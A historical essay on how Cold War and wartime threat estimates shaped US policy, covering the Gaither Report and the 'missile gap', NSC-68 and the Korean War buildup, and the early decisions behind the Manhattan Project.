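On November 7, 1957, a few hours before Eisenhower told television viewers about his new science adviser, a panel of private citizens warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The bombers were vulnerable, but the panel's forecast of Soviet missile strength was badly wrong. Over the next three years, similar forecasts encouraged the belief that there was a "missile gap": that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. By the middle of 1961, the Soviet Union had about four ICBM launchers at its one operational base.

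### The Gaither Report

The panel's original task was to study ways to protect civilians in a nuclear attack. The National Security Council requested the study in April 1957, six months before Sputnik. H. Rowan Gaither, the chairman of the Ford Foundation, led the work until he fell ill in September, and Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, replaced him. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists members including Jerome Wiesner of MIT, and advisers including the former defense secretary Robert Lovett and the banker John McCloy. More than ninety people took part.

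The committee soon widened its assignment. Its members reasoned that preventing a war would protect civilians better than any shelter, so the first need was to protect the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force. In *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* (1961), Morton Halperin traces much of this argument to an earlier secret study by Albert Wohlstetter at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force.

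The Gaither Report, formally the report of the Security Resources Panel (1957), stated that SAC might be "almost completely vulnerable" to a Soviet missile attack by 1959. It proposed spending $19 billion over five years on the striking forces and another $25 billion on protecting civilians, mostly through fallout shelters. The whole defense budget was then about $38 billion a year.

Eisenhower thanked the panel but doubted that the threat was as urgent as it claimed. Three days earlier, he had told its leaders that American forces were stronger than they suggested and that the critical period was about five years away. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that if Americans built shelters that their allies could not afford, "we could surely write off all of our European Allies", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National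 Security Council* (1957).

By January the departments had sorted the panel's 26 recommendations. The *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* and the minutes of the 351st meeting, which the Office of the Historian also publishes, record what became of the main ones:

| Proposal | Response in January 1958 |
|---|---|
| Get about 500 SAC bombers ready to take off on warning of a bomber attack | Accepted, with 157 ready already and 515 due by mid-1959 |
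| Plan for 600 early ICBMs instead of 80 | Raised to 130 |
| Plan for 240 medium-range missiles instead of 60 | Raised to 120 |
| Strengthen forces for small wars | Postponed for study |
| Build fallout shelters nationwide | Refused for the time being |
| Build blast shelters for SAC's aircraft | Refused |

Eisenhower kept the report secret, though he remarked on the day he received it that it would be interesting to see how long the secret lasted. Newspapers had parts of it within about two weeks, and on December 20 Chalmers Roberts published a long account in the *Washington Post*. Halperin concludes that both officials and panel members had talked. Eisenhower still refused to give the text to Johnson's Senate subcommittee, a refusal that *Vacuum*, in The Harvard Crimson, called "an act of political cowardice". The government did not declassify the report until 1973, so for fifteen years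 the public could not read the panel's admission that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

The panel's mistake about missiles came from the underlying intelligence. In his *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* (1957), CIA director Allen Dulles compared the panel's figures on Soviet forces with his agency's recent testimony to the Senate and found almost no difference. The panel had added comparisons with American strength and a timetable of the danger.

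### How four launches became 500 missiles

Before the autumn of 1957, American analysts expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Afterwards, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they expected them between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They had seen four launches from a new Soviet test range, of which two were apparently missile tests and two were Sputniks. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that a true ICBM test program had even begun.

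The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a joint estimate that the intelligence agencies approved that December, stated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs one year after its first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. Later estimates kept lowering the number. The table shows what each estimate implied for mid-1961. The second row uses the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the third uses the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the fourth uses the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

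| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Air Force figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | Same |
| 1959 (approved February 1960) | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA), 50 (Army and Navy) | 200 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | About 50 |
| Actually deployed | About 4 launchers, plus pads at the test range | |

The 1957 estimate says that the figure of 500 ICBMs was chosen "arbitrarily", to test whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile force. It worked out the factories, crews and railway sidings the force would need, priced the launch systems at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, and concluded that Moscow could afford them. U.S. intelligence had no direct evidence of mass production or of launch sites. But the estimate also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted ICBMs as fast as possible, and so it treated what the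 Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build.

The analysts also gave too little weight to the pause in Soviet testing. In January 1958 Allen Dulles reported that the Soviets had not tested an ICBM since early September. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that they were having trouble with the missile. CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) records that the estimators allowed for this partly, by moving the expected date of the first missiles back six months and later lengthening the expected buildup. But they also began to suspect that Soviet engineers needed fewer tests than American engineers did, which made the lack of tests less reassuring.

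By August 1960, US intelligence agencies had still not positively identified an operational Soviet ICBM launch site. Yet their forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 launchers to 700, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although even the Army's figures were too high.

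Without direct evidence, analysts tried to infer what Soviet planners ought to want by calculating how many missiles it would take to wreck SAC's bases. In 1960 they conceded that the answer changed too much with the assumptions to be reliable. According to the estimate of September 1961, the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build a few and wait for a smaller successor. The analysts' calculation had left out that choice. Meanwhile, the Soviets deployed 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and American analysts had estimated that force about right.

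### Who gained from high numbers

The Air Force had an obvious interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force, because it operated the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles that would be used to counter that force. Its intelligence chief predicted that the Soviets would have 880 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1964. In September 1961 he still put the current number at about 50, when most of his colleagues had lowered their estimates to between 10 and 25. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures.

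This pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't prove bad faith. The State Department's intelligence chief also leaned toward the high end in 1960, though his department didn't buy missiles. The Air Force argued that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for a force that merely deterred an attack. If that was true, a large program was likely even where nobody could see it. A service's interests probably influence which assumptions its analysts find natural more than they lead them to lie.

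Soviet officials encouraged the error. In November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that a single factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. American analysts gave some weight to such statements because earlier Soviet announcements about rockets had usually been accurate. In late 1958 they had already raised their estimate of the chance of a small Soviet ICBM force that year from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely", partly because of remarks by Soviet officials. The bluff made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, but it also gave Americans who wanted more missiles their best evidence.

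John F. Kennedy, then a Democratic senator, had warned of a missile gap since 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. He had some official basis. The secret briefing note of January 1958 compared a possible 100 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1959 with 10 American ones. The U-2 photographs that reassured Eisenhower were still secret, and they covered too little of the Soviet Union to settle the question even within the government.

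### Corona and the end of the gap

Photographs from Corona, a secret CIA and Air Force satellite program, settled the dispute over the missile gap. Eisenhower had approved the program in February 1958. Each satellite photographed the ground and dropped its film in a capsule for an aircraft to catch in midair. After a dozen failures, the system worked in August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down a U-2 and ended the flights over their territory. The first successful mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined.

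Corona helped mainly by letting analysts distinguish sites without missiles from sites they had never seen. The published text of the September 1961 estimate omits the names of its sources, but it describes much wider coverage since mid-1960, which fits Corona's flights. Analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many suspected sites had none. Other evidence also contributed, including material that the military writer John Gresham credits to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

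The public learned in stages that there was no missile gap. In February 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters he had found no gap, but the White House promptly disowned the remark. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead.

### What the exaggeration bought

Some of the money went toward fixing real weaknesses. When the Gaither panel reported, only about a tenth of SAC's bombers could have taken off in time to escape an attack, and this weakness needed fixing whether the Soviets had four missiles or 500. The administration also sped up Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that was hard to destroy in a first strike.

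The larger effect was on the number of American weapons. Kennedy accelerated the Polaris and Minuteman missile programs soon after taking office, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the country would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better. Uncertainty about those plans is only part of the explanation, because the administration settled on about 1,000 Minutemen after it knew there was no gap. It was also resisting pressure for many more, and Gresham writes that SAC's commander pressed for 10,000.

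The American buildup put pressure on Moscow. Gilpatric's speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians think he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to offset American superiority. The Soviet Union then built the force that Americans had feared, with 1,527 ICBM launchers by October 1972, according to a declassified estimate that The Black Vault reproduces. It might well have built several hundred anyway, but the American lead gave it a reason to go further. American analysts now underestimated the Soviet buildup. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s missed how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missiles.

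The inflated numbers did much less to change institutions. The Gaither panel had called for more direct lines of command from the defense secretary, and Halperin notes that the 1958 reorganization adopted some of its proposals. But Eisenhower had wanted such changes for years. The clearest new body, the National Reconnaissance Office, came out of the effort to get reliable facts. The Defense Department and the CIA created it in September 1961 to manage spy satellites.

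### Does reform need exaggeration?

Political scientists distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), Chaim Kaufmann looks for claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case judgments on many unrelated points, and double standards for evidence. The 1957 estimate is a borderline case by these criteria because the analysts who wrote it were open about how little they knew. The later treatment of missing launch sites fits the criteria better.

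Kaufmann, writing about the Iraq war, emphasized that a president can use control of secret information to exaggerate a threat. In the missile gap, the president was the skeptic, but his secrecy still did harm because it left him unable to correct people who were free to guess. Officials also had an incentive to guess high, since one who underestimates an enemy may be disgraced after an attack, while one who overestimates can say that the precautions worked.

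There is a serious case for some exaggeration. Theodore Lowi argued in *The End of Liberalism* (1969) that power in American government is so scattered that leaders must oversell a threat to get everyone to act. Eisenhower partly agreed. He told the Gaither group that democracies apparently make such efforts only in a crisis, though he did not think "government by crisis" was the right way to run a country. The alarmed language of NSC-68, a 1950 strategy paper, served a similar purpose. The mistaken belief that Germany was ahead helped drive the wartime atomic bomb project. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, argues more mildly that defense planners have to study the worst case because their job is to reduce risk.

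An exaggerated threat also determines what people buy. It is useful for a planner to say that 500 Soviet missiles are possible, but once others treat that number as likely, they will want hundreds of missiles to match. Sprague didn't need such a forecast to argue for a bomber alert. In the president's office on November 7, he reported how few SAC planes could have taken off in time on a recent day, and the administration accepted his recommendation almost in full.

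## Plans written before the crisis: the Soviet bomb, NSC-68 and Korea

NSC-68, like the Gaither Report seven years later, was a secret paper that called for much larger American forces. Officials in the State and Defense Departments wrote it in early 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. President Truman received it in April and held it back because of its likely cost. In June North Korea invaded South Korea, and by the following January Congress had approved more than three times the military budget Truman had originally requested for the year.

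### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949, and kept the test secret. Five days later an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive debris. According to Burr (2009), the filters set off the 112th alert of a detection system that had been running routinely only since that spring. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111. Further flights, British air samples and rainwater collected by the Navy confirmed the finding.

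The CIA had put the most probable date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, and its analysts repeated this estimate three days before Truman announced the test on September 23, 1949. Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect a test. Truman could therefore choose how the public learned of it, which Eisenhower could not do with Sputnik, and he chose a calm tone. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) told Americans that other countries' development of atomic energy "was to be expected".

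A week later Truman approved cuts in the military budget. Fordham (1997) uses this in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* to challenge the common view that the Soviet bomb and the nearly simultaneous Communist victory in China drove Washington to rearm. Edwin Nourse, the president's chief economic adviser, said that large deficits were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". In October the State Department concluded in a secret review that the United States still had the upper hand, and somebody underlined that passage in red in Truman's copy.

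The test had a quicker effect on weapons policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted research on a hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Opponents cited its cost, uncertain prospects and moral consequences. Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The decision came to depend on whether the Soviet Union could build such a weapon, and in January Truman's advisers told him it could.

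On January 31, 1950, 155 days after the Soviet test, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. In a secret letter the same day, he ordered Acheson and Johnson to reexamine the country's objectives "in peace and war" in light of Soviet nuclear weapons, and their reply became NSC-68.

### What NSC-68 argued

The main author was Paul Nitze, who had just replaced George Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Kennan thought containing the Soviet Union was mainly a political task and that two or three Marine divisions could handle the military part. Nitze had wanted much more military force since the spring of 1949, before the Soviet test. He had worked with European officials who estimated that a force able to stop a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion, and he worried that Congress would provide only $1 billion. The review gave him a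 reason to write down a solution he already had in mind, as Kingdon would expect.

Four members of Nitze's staff worked for about six weeks with a small Defense Department group, which included Major General Truman Landon of the Air Force, representing the Joint Chiefs. Nitze recalled in a 1993 lecture, reprinted in *NSC-68* (Nitze and Drew 1994), that the officers at first wanted only a few more air groups, ships and divisions. Johnson had insisted so often on a ceiling of about $13 billion that they found a large increase hard to imagine. Landon changed his mind after long discussion.

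NSC-68 presents the Cold War as a conflict between freedom and slavery, in which a defeat for free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere. Its military argument is that the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and, by the CIA's estimate, could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. It could then do enough damage to the United States to make an American nuclear threat less believable, so the Western allies would need stronger conventional forces. The Soviet Union was putting about 14 percent of its resources into the military, and the United States about 6 percent of its national product.

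NSC-68 considered four courses. It argued that continuing existing policies would force a gradual American withdrawal from Europe and Asia, and that deliberate isolation would leave the United States to face a stronger enemy alone. It rejected preventive war as morally repugnant and impossible to win quickly. It recommended the fourth course, a rapid military, political and economic buildup, paid for with higher taxes and cuts in other federal programs. It argued that the economy could bear the cost, because Americans' personal consumption had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944 even as the government took far more of the country's output for the war.

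Some of the evidence in NSC-68 was weak. Intelligence agencies later found that only a third of the 175 Soviet divisions were at full strength, and another third were little more than skeletons. Kennan and Charles Bohlen, another of the department's Soviet specialists, thought the drafts exaggerated Moscow's desire to expand. Nitze changed the wording but never satisfied them. Acheson later wrote that the paper was meant to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" into making a decision and carrying it out. Nitze insisted that he had written an assessment for the president, though at the time he had said he wanted "a gospel which lends itself to preaching".

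### Why it carried no price

Acheson told the drafters to leave out cost figures because he wanted the government to settle its policy first and deal with the means separately. Nitze privately expected military spending of about $40 billion a year, three times the existing level. Poole (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, reports that the group discussed figures from $35 billion to $50 billion. Omitting the figures probably made it easier for officials who had publicly defended the spending ceiling to sign.

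Acheson sponsored the plan and found a way around its chief obstacle, Johnson, who had promised Truman to hold military spending down. When the group tried to brief Johnson on March 22, he accused the State Department of working behind his back and ended the meeting after fourteen minutes. Truman heard about this and told the group to carry on. Johnson then left for a NATO meeting, and the draft circulated in the Pentagon while he was away. Soon after he returned, the Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries had endorsed it, and he signed too.

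NSC-68 reached Truman on April 7, 1950. Five days later he sent it to the National Security Council and asked what programs it would require and what they would cost. He said he would not "buy a pig in a poke". In January he had asked Congress for $13.1 billion in military spending authority for fiscal 1951, which began that July. Of this, $12.8 billion was new. On May 4 he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than that one and that "we are not alarmed in any sense of the word".

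The Budget Bureau used the delay to write a strong critique of NSC-68. It acknowledged a case for stronger forces but rejected the "neat dichotomy" between slavery and freedom, which it thought meant little to people in many poor countries. The Bureau argued that the Soviet Union's best weapon in those countries was revolt against social and economic injustice, and that military spending would not remove the causes of revolt. It also complained that NSC-68 had drawn no lessons from the Communist victory in China.

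### Korea and the money

North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. Burr writes that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support the North Korean plan, so it may have contributed to the invasion. Truman and his advisers assumed that Moscow was behind the attack and feared that the Soviets would strike elsewhere, perhaps in Western Europe. NSC-68 had already described such a danger, so they had an interpretation of the war and a plan for responding to it.

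| Date | Step | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| July 24, 1950 | Truman requests another $10.5 billion for the armed forces | 29 |
| August 1 | He requests another $4 billion in military aid for allies | 37 |
| August 4 | He requests another $1.2 billion for the armed forces | 40 |
| September 30 | He approves the conclusions of NSC-68 | 97 |
| December 1 | He requests another $16.8 billion for the armed forces | 159 |
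| December 14 | He approves a program to carry out NSC-68 | 172 |
| January 6, 1951 | He signs the last of these military appropriations | 195 |

Funding for the buildup began before Truman formally adopted the plan. In September he accepted NSC-68's conclusions but sent the detailed program back for revision. Two months later a Chinese offensive drove American and allied troops back from North Korea's northern border, and the Defense Department decided to reach the force levels it had planned for 1954 by June 1952. Truman had refused in April to commit to the plan without knowing its cost, but the program he approved in December had no new estimate of what the faster buildup would cost.

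By January 1951 military appropriations for fiscal 1951 had reached $43.0 billion, up from an original request of $13.1 billion. Adding $5.2 billion in military aid gives $48.2 billion, which is probably where some histories get their higher figure. Spending rose more slowly because weapons take time to build. In January 1950 Truman had forecast military spending of $13.5 billion for fiscal 1951. A letter of April 1951 from the Truman Library (1951) puts defense spending at $19.4 billion for fiscal 1951 and $39.5 billion for the next year, close to Nitze's private estimate.

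The forces were to grow at a similar pace. The figures below come from Poole, and the last column shows the goals that the Joint Chiefs first set for 1954:

| | In service, June 30, 1950 | Goal for June 1951 | Goal for June 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel | 1.45 million | 2.81 million | 3.21 million |
| Army divisions | 10, of which 9 were under strength | 17 | 18 |
| Major warships | 238 | 322 | 397 |
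| Air Force wings | 48 | 70 | 95 |

### New institutions

Most of the money went to enlarging existing services, but the war also changed who held authority. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 had committed its members to defend one another without giving them a joint command. In December 1950 they appointed Eisenhower supreme commander of an integrated force in Europe, and his headquarters opened in April 1951. The United States stationed more troops in Europe, and the allies began to plan for a German military contribution. Truman began to use the National Security Council more. He had attended only 12 of its 51 meetings before the war, and in July 1950 he ordered it to meet every week.

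Codebreaking took longer to reorganize. The Armed Forces Security Agency, set up by the Defense Department in 1949, had little control over the separate codebreaking units of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and its performance in Korea disappointed the people who relied on it. After an outside inquiry, Truman ordered its replacement by the National Security Agency in a secret memorandum of October 24, 1952. This was 852 days after the invasion of South Korea. NSC-68 had called for better intelligence in a single line but had not proposed a new agency, so officials had to work out a plan after the shock.

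### Would the buildup have come without Korea?

The usual view is that the military buildup would not have happened without the Korean War, at least not on the same scale. John Lewis Gaddis, in *Strategies of Containment* (1982), argues that the invasion seemed to confirm NSC-68's main claims. According to Fordham, Melvyn Leffler also holds that the report languished until the war because Truman feared large deficits. Acheson later doubted that a great expansion would have happened if the Russians had not been "stupid enough" to instigate the attack.

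Fordham disagrees and argues that by the spring of 1950 Truman had decided to rearm. In Fordham's account, the president's attitude changed because his advisers had changed. Leon Keyserling, who believed the economy could support much more military spending, had taken over from Nourse. The State Department had persuaded Truman to move Frank Pace, a determined budget cutter, from the Budget Bureau to the Army. By late May a White House aide was preparing a presidential speech on NSC-68. National health insurance and other costly domestic proposals had by then disappeared from a list of urgent legislation. On June 16 Averell Harriman joined the White House staff, partly to coordinate work on the plan.

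This evidence makes it likely that Truman had given up on further cuts, but it is less clear how large an increase he had in mind. On May 23 he told budget officials that the program was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". On July 3 the Joint Chiefs approved goals for 1954 of 12 Army divisions and 69 Air Force wings. The Korean War had not yet affected these goals, and the Chiefs later submitted them as their estimate of what NSC-68 required. The chief of naval operations had priced a slightly smaller force at $15.3 billion. Without the war, Truman would probably have asked for a moderate increase, though Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether Congress would have passed it.

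By September 1, under the same strategy paper, NSC-68, the Joint Chiefs were asking for 18 divisions and 95 wings, and the Air Force alone had proposed 130 wings. The paper did not specify forces or costs, so once money became available, each service could use it to justify the forces it wanted. A vague plan is easier to get signed before a crisis, but it does little to limit what agencies ask for afterwards.

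The plan also fitted the crisis only partly. NSC-68 called for forces that could fight limited wars such as Korea, but when the Joint Chiefs worked out what forces it required, they gave priority to the needs of a general war with the Soviet Union. In September the National Security Council's staff warned that the recommended forces might not be able to defeat a large Soviet-backed attack elsewhere on the Soviet border. The invasion showed that a Communist government would use force across a frontier. This made the whole of NSC-68 more persuasive, including parts that Korea had not tested, such as the claim that 1954 would be especially dangerous.

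A prepared plan saves time, and in 1950 it gave officials a reason to look beyond the immediate needs of the war. But people under pressure often fund the plan they already have, whether or not it is the best response to the shock. Officials can most safely estimate a plan's cost and debate its assumptions before a shock occurs. The Budget Bureau had begun to do this in May 1950, but within weeks the war made its objections much easier to ignore.

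## Action without a public shock: the Manhattan Project

In October 1941, two months before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt agreed to a much larger American effort on the atomic bomb. No enemy had tested such a weapon, and the public was not asking for one. Roosevelt acted on a secret British study that Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's war research, had described to him. Secret information thus prompted government action as Sputnik did in 1957, although in 1941 the country was already preparing for war.

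### The first $6,000

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei in a chain reaction. American scientists first told the government about fission in March 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi met Navy officials. The Navy asked to be kept informed, according to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official 1945 account.

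Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt warning that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany seemed to be interested. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented it to him on October 11, 1939. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), Roosevelt worried about finding the money but was persuaded over breakfast the next day. He appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. In February 1940 the Army and Navy gave the committee $6,000 for materials, and by November it had spent about half.

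In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) later argued that administrators' "mistaken attitude" toward the scientists had crippled the work from the start. He had some grounds for this, but the scientific case for a bomb was also weak. Only one form of uranium, uranium-235, seemed suitable. It makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal, and nobody knew how much of it a bomb would need or how to separate it in quantity. In 1939, Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

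In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that about one pound of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They had no evidence of a German project, but the underlying physics was public, so German scientists could have reached the same result. They argued that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb and that the best reply would be a threat to use one in return. Britain therefore had to start before it knew what Germany was doing. Their figure of one pound was far too low, but it made the bomb look like an industrial problem that a country might solve during the war. That spring the British government set up a group of scientists, code-named the MAUD Committee, to study the bomb.

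### A sponsor before a plan

The main change in the United States in 1940 was that uranium research gained a sponsor in Bush, who headed the Carnegie Institution, a private research organization in Washington. He wanted scientists to have a voice in the White House before the country entered the war. He met Roosevelt in June, when France was about to fall, and in less than ten minutes won approval for a National Defense Research Committee. The new committee, with Bush as chairman, took over the Uranium Committee and removed its military members. A year later, six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Roosevelt created the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order. Bush directed it and reported directly to the president.

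Public events therefore helped create the office that later started the bomb program. The office contracted universities and companies to do research in their own laboratories. By October 1941 its work involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists, according to *A New Endless Frontier* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2026), a technology policy group.

Uranium was a small part of this effort. Smyth counts sixteen approved projects by November 1941, worth about $300,000 together, when one radar laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million. Bush wanted weapons that would be ready for the coming war, but his advisers could not promise him one. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee told him that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. A second report, on July 11, supported more research but offered no immediate use for it.

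### The MAUD report

Several days later, Bush and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, received a draft of the British study. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief". It now judged that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee expected the bomb to produce "decisive results in the war".

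The new estimate of feasibility probably prompted Bush to act, since he held the same post and feared the same enemy as he had the week before. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the British report's influence to its specific plans and to its authors' standing with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, had also been pressing Bush to move faster since early 1941, and new American measurements looked encouraging. The Nuclear Museum quotes Conant as telling colleagues in September, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

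The MAUD Committee was right that a bomb was possible but wrong about much else. In December 1942 American planners estimated that a plant with the same daily output as the one the committee had proposed would cost $150 million, more than seven times the British figure. The British had also dismissed plutonium, an artificial element that later fueled the first bomb tested. Leaders trusted the committee's assessment despite its errors, most of which made the project look cheaper and quicker than it was.

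Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the result. The Academy (1941) reported on November 6 that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that the separation plant might cost $50 million to $100 million and that bombs could be available in three or four years. The time estimate proved about right. Smyth calls the British and American studies independent because the American committee never saw the British report. But the Academy's appendix cites a secret British calculation of the bomb's efficiency, so the check was only partly independent.

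### What Roosevelt decided, and what Pearl Harbor added

On October 9, 1941, without waiting for the Academy, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt agreed to a broader program, a new organization, money from a special source and a full exchange of information with Britain. He limited discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, the secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff. Bush could ask the Army about construction, but he had to return for permission before going beyond research and development.

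On December 6 Conant told the uranium scientists that the government would make an "all out" effort. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the next day. By then Roosevelt had decided who would control the program and that it would expand, but had not approved any production plants.

Funding increased later, and not all at once. On December 16, with the country at war, Bush still expected the next stage to cost only four or five million dollars.

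| Date | Estimate of feasibility | Person in charge | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | A bomb is conceivable | Briggs | $6,000 |
| November 1941 | A bomb is likely to work and could be ready in three or four years | Bush | About $300,000 in approved projects |
| December 1941 | Same | Bush | $4 million to $5 million for research and pilot plants |
| June 1942 | Four production methods look workable | Bush, with the Army taking over construction | $85 million |
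| December 1942 | A chain reaction has worked in Chicago | General Leslie Groves | $400 million to $500 million |

The war gave the work a deadline and made large sums easier to obtain, but the science was improving in the same months. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), sent in March, Bush said the subject had become more important because technical results suggested that the explosive was more powerful and that a bomb would need less of it. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". Even without Pearl Harbor, the United States would probably have tried to find out whether a bomb could be built. It is much less likely that a country at peace would have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on several unproven methods at once.

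Historians disagree about which decision started the Manhattan Project. A handwritten note from Roosevelt to Bush beginning "V. B. OK" is often cited as the approval and dated January 19, 1942, but the physicist Cameron Reed points out that the month may read "Jun". The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, whom Reed cites, date the basic decision to October 9, 1941. Gosling thinks no single decision created the project.

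The delay before the founding act is equally hard to determine, because it depends on which event starts the count. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District by general order on August 13, 1942. That was 394 days after the date of the official MAUD report, 308 days after Bush's October meeting, and 1,037 days after Sachs brought Einstein's letter to the White House.

### The Army takes over

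Bush gave up the program voluntarily. In his March letter he proposed handing it to the War Department once production was near, because his office was not equipped to build factories. The Army's Corps of Engineers could build them, pay for them out of its construction funds, and keep them secret. No armed service had an atomic program to lose in 1942, whereas in 1957 the services fought hard to keep ARPA from taking their satellites.

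The transfer still began badly. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and he and the scientists had no good way to settle disagreements. On September 17 the Army put Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for the project. These ratings determined how soon wartime projects received scarce materials.

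Groves reported to a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush, a general and an admiral, with Conant as Bush's alternate. This gave the scientists a voice in decisions without making Groves consult several agencies. Bush's office transferred its remaining research contracts to the Army in May 1943.

When Groves took over, nobody could confidently choose among the ways of making material for a bomb. The two forms of uranium are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by their tiny difference in weight. They could spin uranium gas in centrifuges, force it through a porous barrier, or use magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. They could also make plutonium in a "pile", an early nuclear reactor. In May 1942 Conant thought all four methods were about equally likely to succeed and feared that dropping any one might cause a serious delay. His committee recommended pursuing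 them all.

In November the Military Policy Committee canceled the centrifuge, whose test models kept breaking. It sent the other three methods straight to full-scale construction, skipping the pilot plants in which engineers normally find their mistakes. On December 1, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works, although DuPont had warned that the chances of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 were low. Fermi's pile in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

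The committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) went to the policy group on December 15. It estimated the total cost at about $400 million, though Gosling says Roosevelt approved $500 million on December 28. The estimated size of an efficient bomb had risen from 5–10 kilograms in June to about 25 kilograms, which meant larger plants. The committee also asked the government to cover contractors against any loss, including claims made many years later. It warned that the project might not be worth continuing for use in the war unless it received the highest priorities for materials.

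The project ultimately cost about $2.2 billion. More than 100,000 people worked on it, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018), and many did not know what they were making until the Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima. Gosling argues that secrecy sped up the work because Groves could ignore ordinary political considerations as long as the White House supported him. The project built factories before testing its methods and cost several times its estimate, so it would have had a harder time in Congress if it had been public.

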